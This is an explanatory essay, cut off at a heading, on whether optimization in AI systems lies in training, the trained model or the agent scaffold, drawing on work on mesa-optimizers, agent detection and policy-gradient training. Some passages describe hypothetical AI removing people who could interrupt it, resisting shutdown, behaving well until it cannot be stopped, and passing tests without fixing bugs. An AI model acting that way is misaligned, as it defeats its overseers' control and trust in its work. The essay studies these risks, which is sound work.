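# Whose optimization? Training, trained models and agent systems in arguments about AI risk

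## What does it mean to say that something optimizes?

Optimization, in computer science and engineering, means finding or producing something that ranks high on some measure, such as a delivery route that costs little or a bridge that carries its load with little steel. Writers on AI risk use the word more loosely, as when they refer to an AI system's "optimization power" or the "optimization pressure" behind its behaviour. Many of their arguments conclude that a system which optimizes strongly for slightly the wrong thing will do great harm. Whether such an argument holds depends on what is doing the optimizing, which could be the training process, the trained model or an agent system that uses the model.

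To build a coding agent, a company first trains a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, to predict an enormous body of writing. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the network so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more frequent. Finally, engineers put the model in a software loop that passes it a bug report, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and repeats until the tests pass or time runs out. People who watch the agent work will be inclined to say that "it" optimizes for passing tests.

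That optimization could be in any of four places. It could be in the training process, which, over a very large number of attempts, pushed the network toward whatever scored well. It could be in the trained model, the network with its weights fixed, if the network works out internally which repair is best. It could be in a search at inference time, when people use the model and its weights normally stay fixed. For instance, the system could write fifty repairs and keep the one that passes the most tests. Or it might be in the scaffold and the organization around the model. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that supplies prompts, memory, tools, loops and checks. The organization is the people who choose the tasks, rewrite the prompts and withdraw the versions that customers dislike.

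### How training changes a network

Nearly all training of neural networks uses gradient descent, which is easiest to see with a single number. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, works through a program that finds the square root of two. The program holds an estimate, x, and a function, (x² − 2)², that falls to zero when x² equals 2. It starts at x = 1 and computes the function's slope, 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 there. A negative slope means that the function falls as x grows, so the program increases x a little. With a step size of 0.001, the new estimate is 1.004, and the value of the function drops from 1 to about 0.984. After a thousand or so steps, the estimate has settled on 1.41421 and the program can stop.

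A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of the one estimate. Training reduces a function called the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, the score that a grader gives to an attempt. The network's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given situation, and training changes the weights so that the policy gives more probability to actions that led to high reward.

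When training ends, engineers normally freeze the weights. An agent that repairs a customer's program a month later receives no reward and learns nothing lasting from the job; only its input text changes from step to step. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out that the training objective then affects the agent's actions only through having determined which network training produced. We can therefore ask at least two questions about an agent trained to pass tests. The first is what shaped it, which people usually describe by saying it was "optimized for" passing tests. The second is what it steers toward now, which is what "optimizing for" ought to mean.

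### Small targets, measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, described optimization as hitting a small target in a large space. His example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a car of any kind. The Corolla is optimized without being optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

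Yudkowsky measures optimization power in bits. With all possible outcomes ranked by preference, it is the base-two logarithm of the total number of outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one that occurred. For example, a program with ten on/off settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If exactly one of them passes a test, a process that lands on it has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If four combinations pass, the target is 1 in 256, or 8 bits. A target of one in a million is about 20 bits.

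Choosing a baseline is harder than doing the arithmetic. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that nobody has said what counts as one of the "million random tries" in a one-in-a-million result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, which is the spread of outcomes one would expect if nobody acted, or if the agent took some default action. How much credit each part of a system gets depends on the default, and different defaults can give different correct figures. Say the scaffold draws 1,024 repairs from the model and keeps the best one. If the default is the model's ordinary output, this selection adds about 10 bits. If the default is random keystrokes, even a mediocre repair is extremely improbable, because hardly any strings of characters are working programs, and almost all of the bits belong to training and to the programmers whose code the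 model trained on.

Yudkowsky ran into the same problem himself. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he observed that the optimization in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, happens once if we count the programmers' work, and again in every game if we count the machine's. When a reader objected that a car-maker owes most of his success to the society around him, Yudkowsky agreed, adding that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science. He gave this dependence on society as a reason for talking about "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers".

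The figure also leaves out the resources used to reach the result. One reader of the 2008 essays complained that exhaustive search would usually come out as the "best" algorithm. Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide by the resources used, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization. A later commenter distinguished power, which one reads off the result, from effort, which depends on the method and how much computation it uses, and suggested that "optimization pressure" usually refers to effort. This seems right about a good deal of usage, and it means that equal optimization power can involve different amounts of optimization pressure, since ten bits may come from about a thousand blind draws or from one good inference.

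A high figure does not prove that an optimizer is present. Yudkowsky held that highly optimized events are strong evidence of optimization, but a commenter added that this depends on how probable the event is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. If every optimizer one could expect in some setting would reach 100 bits, an outcome of just 10 bits is evidence against there being one. Someone also has to supply the ranking of outcomes. One of the difficult cases in *Defining optimization* is the trivial target, where one looks at whatever happened and declares that the system was aiming at exactly that. Yudkowsky's answer was to speak of a goal only where doing so improves prediction. A chess player facing Deep Blue cannot foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win, so attributing a goal to it improves prediction. If a coin always lands heads, attributing a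 goal to it predicts nothing beyond that.

Flint doubts that one should look for a separate optimizer. He defines an optimizing system as one that includes both the engine and the object being optimized, and that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points, even when something disturbs it along the way. The square-root program qualifies because it still arrives at 1.41421 if someone replaces its estimate with another positive number halfway through. A tree also qualifies, though it makes no sense to ask which part of it does the optimizing and which part is optimized. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the optimizer and the vase is the object. The coding agent looks more like the robot, because it can recover if someone alters the file it is editing but stops if its own machinery is damaged. But that machinery includes both the weights and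 the loop, and removing either one stops the agent.

### Selection and control

Measuring optimization in bits does not distinguish between processes that reach the same result by different means. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) thought that this conflated two kinds of optimization, selection, as in a search algorithm, and control, as in a missile.

Demski distinguishes selection from control. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, is an example of selection. It builds and scores one candidate after another, such as particular sets of weights for a network, and finds better ones over many rounds. It can construct any candidate, trying one doesn't make the others worse, and only the final output counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has sensors and fins but only one flight. It receives partial information on the way, each correction changes which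 corrections are possible afterwards, and it can't go back to try another course. The distinction also affects how optimization is measured. The output of a selection process can be compared with a randomly chosen candidate, because the candidates are available to choose from. For the missile, the "large space" consists of flights that never took place, and people can reasonably disagree about what those were.

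Either kind can contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it plays each game once and can't take back a move, but it chooses its moves by searching through huge numbers of them and scoring each one. According to Demski, this is the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. Selection also often produces controllers, as when engineers train a network to steer a robot by running it through a physics simulator. Search algorithms themselves involve some control, since each evaluation uses computing time and a good algorithm must decide well which candidate to look at next, knowing it can't recover that time. Demski objects that people who mix up the two kinds confuse the map with the territory. A search inside a controller ranks options by the controller's model of the world, but what the controller achieves depends on the world itself.

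In the coding agent, selection and control alternate. Training selects a policy, the policy acts as a controller, and a scaffold that keeps the best of fifty repairs selects again. If the agent works in a disposable copy of a program, it can try a change, run the tests and discard the change, so the scaffold has turned a control problem into something close to a selection problem. Once the same agent can send e-mails or delete a live database, it faces the same problem as the missile, because it may not be able to undo what it does. Outside this system, companies and their customers also select, by keeping some products and dropping others. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats firms, markets and evolution as nested optimization processes.

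Demski admits that the boundary between selection and control is not clean. He tries several ways to sharpen it and finds problems with each. The closest fit is that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But evolution, which is plainly selection, has no end result and runs on live organisms. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds can try any machine at any time, as in a search, but every trial costs real money, and Demski classes this as control. By the end he suspects that the two words may describe two ways of analysing a process more than two kinds of process, and he calls himself "still somewhat confused".

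Whether gradient descent counts as selection is also disputed. Demski counts it, and so does *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a later essay that contrasts behaviour selected for its results with behaviour guided by predictions. A reader of that essay objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates to cull and only keeps changing one network. Another replied that each step in effect picks among all the small changes available. That reply is good enough for most purposes, though it stretches the word "selection", and the objection matters for anyone applying lessons from evolution directly to neural networks. According to the essay, people who overlook past selection also tend to underrate how optimized a thing is, because they see little computation happening. A frozen network that answers in a second is an obvious example.

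### Two senses of "optimizer"

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) makes a different distinction. In one sense, an optimizer solves a computational optimization problem. Gradient descent does this, and so does a linear-programming solver, which finds the best values under a set of linear constraints. In the other sense, an optimizer pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. Skalse argues that a thing can be either without being the other. If a linear-programming solver is connected to the controls of a video game, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push the game in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table will learn to steer the game quite reliably, but it runs no internal optimization algorithm, unless picking the largest entry in a row of the table counts as one.

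Skalse made the distinction because he thought that risk arguments slid from one sense to the other. His main example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software meant only as a tool for solving problems. Bostrom supposes that the software becomes very good at organizing its own search and may then find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse says that the passage starts with a premise about a powerful solver and reaches a conclusion about a system that acts on the world, without justifying the step between them.

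One commenter replying to Skalse raised a serious objection. No program runs in a purely mathematical space, the commenter argued, because it runs on a physical computer that always affects its surroundings. On this view, every solver is already an optimizer in the second sense, but one that engineers have contained, and the containment may fail. Another commenter imagined a system built only to fill in missing parts of a fixed body of data. The system becomes capable enough to work out what it is, then makes its predictions easier by affecting the outside world, perhaps through radio signals from its own circuits.

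Skalse accepts that the distinction between solving a problem and steering the world can break down, and he wants people to examine case by case whether it does. He compares a computer that solves large linear programs very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two differ in kind, and the first may well be the better solver. A commenter who agreed with him added that every running computer changes its environment, if only by warming the room, and that what matters is whether it systematically brings about a certain state. This answers the claim that all solvers already steer the world, but it does not show that a very capable solver would remain only a solver, and Skalse does not claim that it would.

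Two other replies bear more directly on the coding agent. According to the first, a solver will not generally rewrite itself into something that acts on the world, but a training process can rewrite it from outside, so a network might be a solver early in training and an agent later. In the second, a reader imagined someone encoding the workings of the world as a logic problem and asking an extremely strong solver for actions that achieve a goal. The reader was inclined to place the solver under the first sense if it only finds the plan; if something carries the plan out, it belongs to both. The coding agent's scaffold does carry the plan out, by running the model's text as commands.

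### The bottle cap and the mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show why results are the wrong standard for deciding whether something is an optimizer. A bottle would lose its water without a well-shaped cap, so judged by results, the cap does what an optimizer would do. But the cap runs no search and compares no options. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible shapes and finding one that works. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classification networks the same way, because gradient descent optimized them for low error but they generally do no optimizing of their own.

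Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its inner workings. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the loss. A planning program also qualifies, as would a trained network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it predicts will do best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" coined as the opposite of "meta", and they call the training process that produced it the base optimizer. Programmers specify the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is roughly the expected total reward, but not the mesa-objective, which is the criterion by which the network ranks its own options.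 Training selects whatever criterion gave good scores, and that criterion may agree with the base objective on the training tasks but differ from it elsewhere. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, not a smaller agent inside it.

One reason to define optimizers by their internal workings, even though outputs are easier to observe, is that any behaviour maximizes some objective. For a bottle cap, we can write a function that gives 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap scores perfectly on it, so a perfect score on some objective doesn't show that a thing is an optimizer. Evan Hubinger gave another reason in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He wanted to ask how likely training is to produce optimizers, and saw no way to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like internally, because a network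 that searches and a network that relies on good habits can behave identically in training.

The host of that podcast, Daniel Filan, has argued against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved with the system than without it. The bottle cap passes that test but shouldn't. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* he adds that some real optimizers fail it. A guard with an equally good substitute waiting outside would be one example, because removing the guard would change nothing even though the guard had been working hard.

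Demski objects that the 2019 definition is too narrow. He places a thermostat, a plant and a guided missile between the bottle cap and the chess program. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula. If so, it does not search over options and is not an optimizer under the definition, however reliably it hits. To Demski, things start to look like agents somewhere before explicit search comes in. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The choice of definition matters for safety because Demski thinks a trained network with no internal search could still steer powerfully toward a bad outcome, in the way a thermostat steers a room. He does not expect such a network to plan a betrayal by behaving well until it could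 no longer be stopped, so a safety check designed to catch planning would find nothing.

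## How can one tell which part of a system is doing the optimizing?

A definition based on inner workings is hard to apply to a trained network, because researchers can read only fragments of the computation its weights carry out. Most proposed tests therefore work from outside. An experimenter disturbs the system, replaces a piece of it or changes what its actions lead to, and watches what happens. According to *Defining optimization*, no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, and people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Unsurprisingly, the tests sometimes give different answers about the same system.

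### Whole systems that settle on a target

Flint's test, which the square-root program passed, is to disturb a system and see whether it still arrives at the same small set of end points. *The ground of optimization* applies the test to the bottle cap, which fails. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, but a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. Moving billiard balls also fail, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. A ball rolling into a valley passes because it recovers from a push, but only weakly, since a low wall will stop it. If we add a capable robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the wall, and Flint calls this system more robust because it withstands more kinds of disturbance.

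The test applies to the system as a whole, so it doesn't identify which part is the agent. Flint thinks this is right. He discusses Filan's puzzle about a person who works to make money and would have to stop if their liver failed. The liver is necessary, but Flint compares asking whether it does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would rather give up the notion of an optimizer and ask only whether the whole system optimizes. He also argues that natural selection does not drive a tree's growth. It may explain how the tree came to exist, but it is not present in the patch of ground where the tree is growing.

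The question matters more for an AI system than for a tree, because someone who wants to prevent harm has to know whether to change the training, replace the model or restrict the software around it. Flint's notion of retargetability helps answer it. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could make it optimize for a different target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot could make it carry a vase to another room, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll somewhere other than the bottom of the valley. The tree is in between, since one would have to alter the genetic code in all of its cells at once. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, doubt that this property can identify the agent, because changing almost anything in a system changes the outcome somehow.

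Another critic complained that Flint's definition is too broad. Bread left in an unattended toaster ends up toasted or burnt even if someone moves it around, so the toaster and bread count as an optimizing system. An animal starving in a place without food grows thin whatever its starting weight, so it would count as optimizing for thinness even while it searches for something to eat. The critic proposed something close to requiring retargetability. An optimizer would be something that could be turned into a good optimizer for many other objectives by a change that is fairly short to describe. A person qualifies because a change of obsession is enough, but a toaster does not, because describing how to turn it into a paperclip maker takes about as long as describing a paperclip maker from scratch.

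This definition is closer to what most people mean by the word. But the critic conceded that an alien drone that conquered worlds by reflex would fall outside it and be just as dangerous.

### Swapping out a part

A more direct way to find the responsible part is to change one part and see whether the optimizing stops. *Optimizer*, a wiki page from the agent theory research group Dovetail, describes such a test. It compares two states of the world that differ only in one region. If the world moves toward the target from one state and not from the other, that is good evidence that the region is responsible, and it makes sense to call the region an optimizer. In Flint's example of the robot and the vase, the region would be the robot. If someone replaces the robot with a heap of the same metal, the vase stays where it is.

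The test works badly where only combinations of parts matter. Dovetail points out that one could build a system that keeps optimizing when any single part is changed but stops when any two or more are. For example, suppose an aircraft has three flight computers that vote on every correction. If an engineer replaces one with a faulty computer, the other two outvote it and the aircraft flies as before, so testing them one at a time would lead her to conclude that none of them steers the aircraft. Yet if she replaces any two, it goes off course. Testing combinations would avoid this mistake, but a system of twenty parts has more than a million of them. Dovetail mentions a related idea, synergistic information, which several sources carry together but none carries alone. If a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, one must know the positions of both switches to tell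 whether it is on. A neural network may well be like this, since networks tend to spread what they learn over many weights.

The swap can also wrongly identify parts that merely keep the system running as the optimizer. Replacing a healthy liver with a diseased one stops the person from earning money, and cutting the power to the coding agent's computer stops the repairs. A stricter version would substitute a part that works equally well but is set differently, then check whether the system steers toward a different outcome. Exchanging one healthy liver for another does not change what the person is after, but rewriting the robot's stored destination changes where the vase goes.

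A region that passes the swap test in one setting may fail it in another. Dovetail notes that an optimizer may stop being one if someone moves it or changes its surroundings, and suggests measuring its robustness by how much change it can survive. A trained model that repairs programs well inside one scaffold might achieve nothing inside another, so the swap test gives more evidence about the model in that setting than about the model alone.

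### Does a goal predict the behaviour?

Other researchers leave the system intact and ask whether attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it does. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a thing when this helps to predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies it to an object that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description is a table that gives the object's next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. In an "agent" description, the object is heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The paper starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the object's moves, the probability that it is an agent.

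An object that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. An object that ran in circles was classified as a device. So was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

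Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since the mechanical description "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, is a clearer case. Its policy network, the component that proposes moves, plays at a high level even without the program's usual search through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would have to list an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at go" takes six words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system may be much easier to describe in terms of goals even if it only reacts.

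*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Its first example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs toward it 80% of the time. An observer who knows nothing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but not perfectly competent, gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, which raises the average to −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also has 0.69, because the measure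 reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse reaches the cheese or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area from one square to several, the goal-directedness score of the best policy for that target fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming at it.

The score also depends on which outcomes the experimenter thinks to measure. If the model is steering toward something nobody measures, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues see little to learn from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes, because any policy that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions.

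These measures also have trouble showing which part of a system does the optimizing. They are based on what the system does under given conditions, and a network that learned its good moves long ago can make the same moves as a player who works them out on the spot. Kenton and colleagues object to Orseau's approach with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, but the rock is not trying to stop it. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this objection and suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely fit its behaviour so far.

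### What if the actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that an agent acts for reasons, and define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe, by contrast, would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

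They explain the test with another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it steps left, the probability is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese steps right. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change steps left. Making the ice so slippery that p = 0.25 has the same effect, because the mouse is then more likely to reach a side by stepping the other way. If both changes are made, they cancel out and the mouse steps right.

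Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram. The ordinary nodes stand for what happens in a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism node, which stands for how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the slip probability for the position, and the cheese's likely location for getting the cheese. The arrows between ordinary nodes run forward in time, from choice to position to cheese. The arrows between mechanism nodes run the other way, because the slip probability and the cheese's likely location both affect the decision rule. An experimenter finds these arrows by changing one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed. If the system is only a chain of events in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, no mechanism affects any other and the diagram contains no agent.

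A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means. The cheese has no later effects in the diagram that the experimenter could remove in the same way, so it counts as the goal.

A pre-policy intervention is a change made before the agent settles on its decision rule, and the agent knows about it. A post-policy intervention is made afterwards, without the agent's knowledge. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse in the grid, and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. If the cheese is mostly on the left over many trials, the mouse will learn to go left, which is the pre-policy case. If the mouse has already learned to go right and the experimenter moves the cheese for only one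 trial, it will go right as usual and probably miss the cheese, which is the post-policy case. No agent could have done better, so the second experiment is not evidence that the mouse isn't an agent. If a system fails to adapt, either it is not an agent or it did not receive information about the change in a form it could use.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on whenever the room is too cold, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the device would do, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning counts as an agent because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy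 in general does not, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This is the clearest answer any of the tests gives to whose optimization it is, but the proof that the procedure recovers the right diagram assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy. The procedure also goes wrong when a robot and the person it assists share one goal, because it treats their decisions as those of a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the result is only a yes or no, with no degrees.

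The answer also changes with the variables in the diagram, as Kenton and colleagues show with a thermometer. If the diagram contains the designer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of variables.

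Examining the parts of a system separately can hide what they optimize for together. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" picks actions by following the predictions of a "critic", which tries only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Someone who draws the critic as the sole agent will conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this plainly wrong, since the actor and critic together do steer toward reward. Their procedure identifies two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram that merges the parts shows one agent with an incentive to control the reward.

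### Organisms and natural selection

Biologists face a similar choice about what to treat as the agent. According to the University of Bristol's summary of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, the standard way of thinking about agents in evolutionary biology is to treat an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal such as survival or reproduction, with its traits as strategies. Okasha distinguishes this from treating natural selection itself as the agent. That second view is common in popular culture, where people describe "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst (Veit 2021, *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*).

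Selection can adapt one trait of an animal while the animal itself adapts another. A hare may grow a white coat every winter even where snow has stopped falling, which makes it easier for foxes to see. Over many generations, selection may turn the population brown, because brown hares leave more young, but the individual hare doesn't adapt its coat to the lack of snow. If a fox starts to wait beside one path, though, the same hare may take another path that evening. Whether the hare or the selection process counts as the adapting system depends on the trait and on how long one watches, so writers who draw lessons for AI from evolution need to keep track of which one they mean.

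### Four systems that play by changed rules

The rest of this section applies Kenton and colleagues' test to the thermostat and to three systems that play a game. They do not discuss two of these systems, the tree-search program and the prompted language model. In each case, the change is to what actions lead to.

A thermostat reacts to the temperature but does not adapt, because its rule stays the same. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will make a cold room colder for as long as the power lasts. The system adapts only if we include the manufacturer, which can change the rule in the next model.

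If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, a frozen network that plays without any search would lose, because it would receive the same board positions as before and propose the same moves. Under the old rules, it will usually find a good reply even to a strange move. The network and the board together therefore pass Flint's test, and on the view of Orseau and colleagues the network is easy to describe as wanting to win. The network fails only when the consequences of its moves change. If we extend the boundary to include training, and the time window to cover another training run, the system adapts, because the new rule would reward different moves and training would produce a different network.

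A tree-search program plays by simulating sequences of moves and scoring the positions they lead to. If a programmer edits its scoring rule so that the player with less territory wins, it plays differently at once, without retraining. It may still play badly if it evaluates unfinished games with a network trained under the old rule. If the referee's rule changes but the program's does not, it keeps searching for positions that now lose, because a controller's search ranks options by its own model of the world. Whether the program passes the test depends on whether its stored rules count as information it consults, in which case it adapted to new information, or as part of the program itself, in which case the programmer has built a new program.

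A language model makes the boundary harder to draw. A user can write in the prompt that the player with less territory now wins, and a capable model will try to play accordingly, if imperfectly, with no change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a human about a change in what actions lead to, for example in ordinary language. The same is now true of language models. The prompt should state only the new scoring rule, since a model told to play for less territory may merely be following that instruction. A further test is to tell the model that a coin toss will decide the winner whatever it does. If it was adjusting its play in order to win, changing the scoring rule should then make no difference to its moves.

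Whether the policy changes when the new rule is announced depends on how we define the system and its policy. If the system is the bare network and its policy is the whole mapping from possible prompts to replies, the policy stays the same. The network is a fixed function from text to text, and it responds differently to the announcement just as a thermostat responds differently to a different temperature. If the system is the model with its prompt, and its policy is the way it chooses moves during one conversation, the policy changes with the announced rule and the system meets the definition of an agent. Both descriptions are correct, so "the frozen model is not an agent" is incomplete until someone specifies where the system ends and when its policy becomes fixed.

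The second description is more useful for predicting what a language model will do next. Developers can expect a frozen go network to play the same moves when the rules change. By contrast, telling the coding agent from the previous section in its prompt that the usual backup command now erases the live database should be enough to make it look for another way to save its work. The agent will probably avoid the command just as readily if the statement is false, because the prompt is its only source of information about the change.

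## Does training for reward produce a model that pursues reward?

Reinforcement learning made the coding agent's high-scoring attempts more frequent. Whether this means the finished agent wants high scores depends on how a reward changes a network, and the mathematics of a single training step is simple enough to work through by hand.

### What a reward does to the weights

Policy-gradient methods, which companies commonly use to train language models by reinforcement, try to raise the average reward. Call the weights θ, and suppose that in some situation the policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the grader gives that action a reward R(a). The average reward, J, is then the sum of π(a)R(a) over all possible actions. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards that the grader attaches to the actions, so the slope of J is the sum of R(a)∇π(a), where ∇ stands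 for the slope with respect to every weight. Since ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), we can also write the slope as

∇J = E[R(a) ∇log π(a)]

Here E means the average over the actions that the policy takes, so the slope is the expected value of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. The algorithm can estimate this average without trying every action. It lets the policy act, looks up the reward and shifts the weights by

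Δθ = α R(a) ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size. The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the reward determines how far the weights move in that direction.

Suppose a policy chooses between two repairs, A and B, and its only two weights are a score, or logit, for each repair. The probability of A is e^(score of A) divided by the sum of e^(score of A) and e^(score of B). Both scores start at 0, so each repair has a probability of 0.50. The policy picks A and receives a reward of 1. The slope of the log of A's probability is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 with respect to A's score and −0.50 with respect to B's. Training changes each score by the step size times the reward times the slope. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.50 and −0.50, and the probability of A rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.88, a reward of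 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.27.

In this calculation, the reward only multiplies the weight change. The network does not receive the number 1 as an input, and the formula does not require the network to have any representation of reward, before or after the step. The step would be the same whether repair A fixed the bug or passed the test without fixing the bug.

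Most real tasks take many actions. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt, so without discounting every action has the same multiplier. If the coding agent issues forty commands and passes the tests, the algorithm reinforces all forty, including any that did nothing useful. Over many attempts the useless ones gain nothing on average, because the alternatives succeed just as often. A language model's actions are pieces of text, so the same applies to any reasoning it writes before it acts. If it writes that the tests cover only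 two inputs, and this remark helps it pass, it becomes more likely to write the remark next time.

### Optimized for reward, or optimizing for it

Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of Hubinger and colleagues' paper on mesa-optimizers, adapted his essay *Utility ≠ Reward* from a talk he gave in 2019. By "utility" he loosely means whatever goal a system pursues. In his example, an agent gets a reward for reaching the exit door in a series of mazes, where the door always happens to be red. Engineers then freeze the agent's policy and put it in new mazes with blue exit doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exit, or it might twitch and walk into walls. It might also go competently to a red object in every maze. In that case it is natural to say that the agent is pursuing red things, although the designers meant to reward it for reaching doors.

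Mikulik supports this by arguing that reward reaches the policy only through changes to its weights, and that one cannot pursue something one has no direct access to. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a student can use an idea of what examiners like to work for a good mark that the examiner has not yet given. The argument does show that a policy can pursue only its own representation of something, and that training may or may not have produced an accurate representation of reward. The coding agent is a less clear case than the maze agent, because it can often read the test file, which contains a large part of its reward function.

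This distinction divides the safety problem into two tasks. Developers have to find a reward function that would be safe to maximize, which researchers call outer alignment, and then get a model to pursue it, which they call inner alignment. Proving that the reward is the right one would not accomplish the second task. Mikulik expects the model's goal to differ from the reward by default, because many different goals fit the same training behaviour and because a simple substitute for the reward may be easier to learn. He also suggests that developers might drop this two-step approach and treat the reward function as one of several tools for giving the model a good goal.

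### Turner's argument

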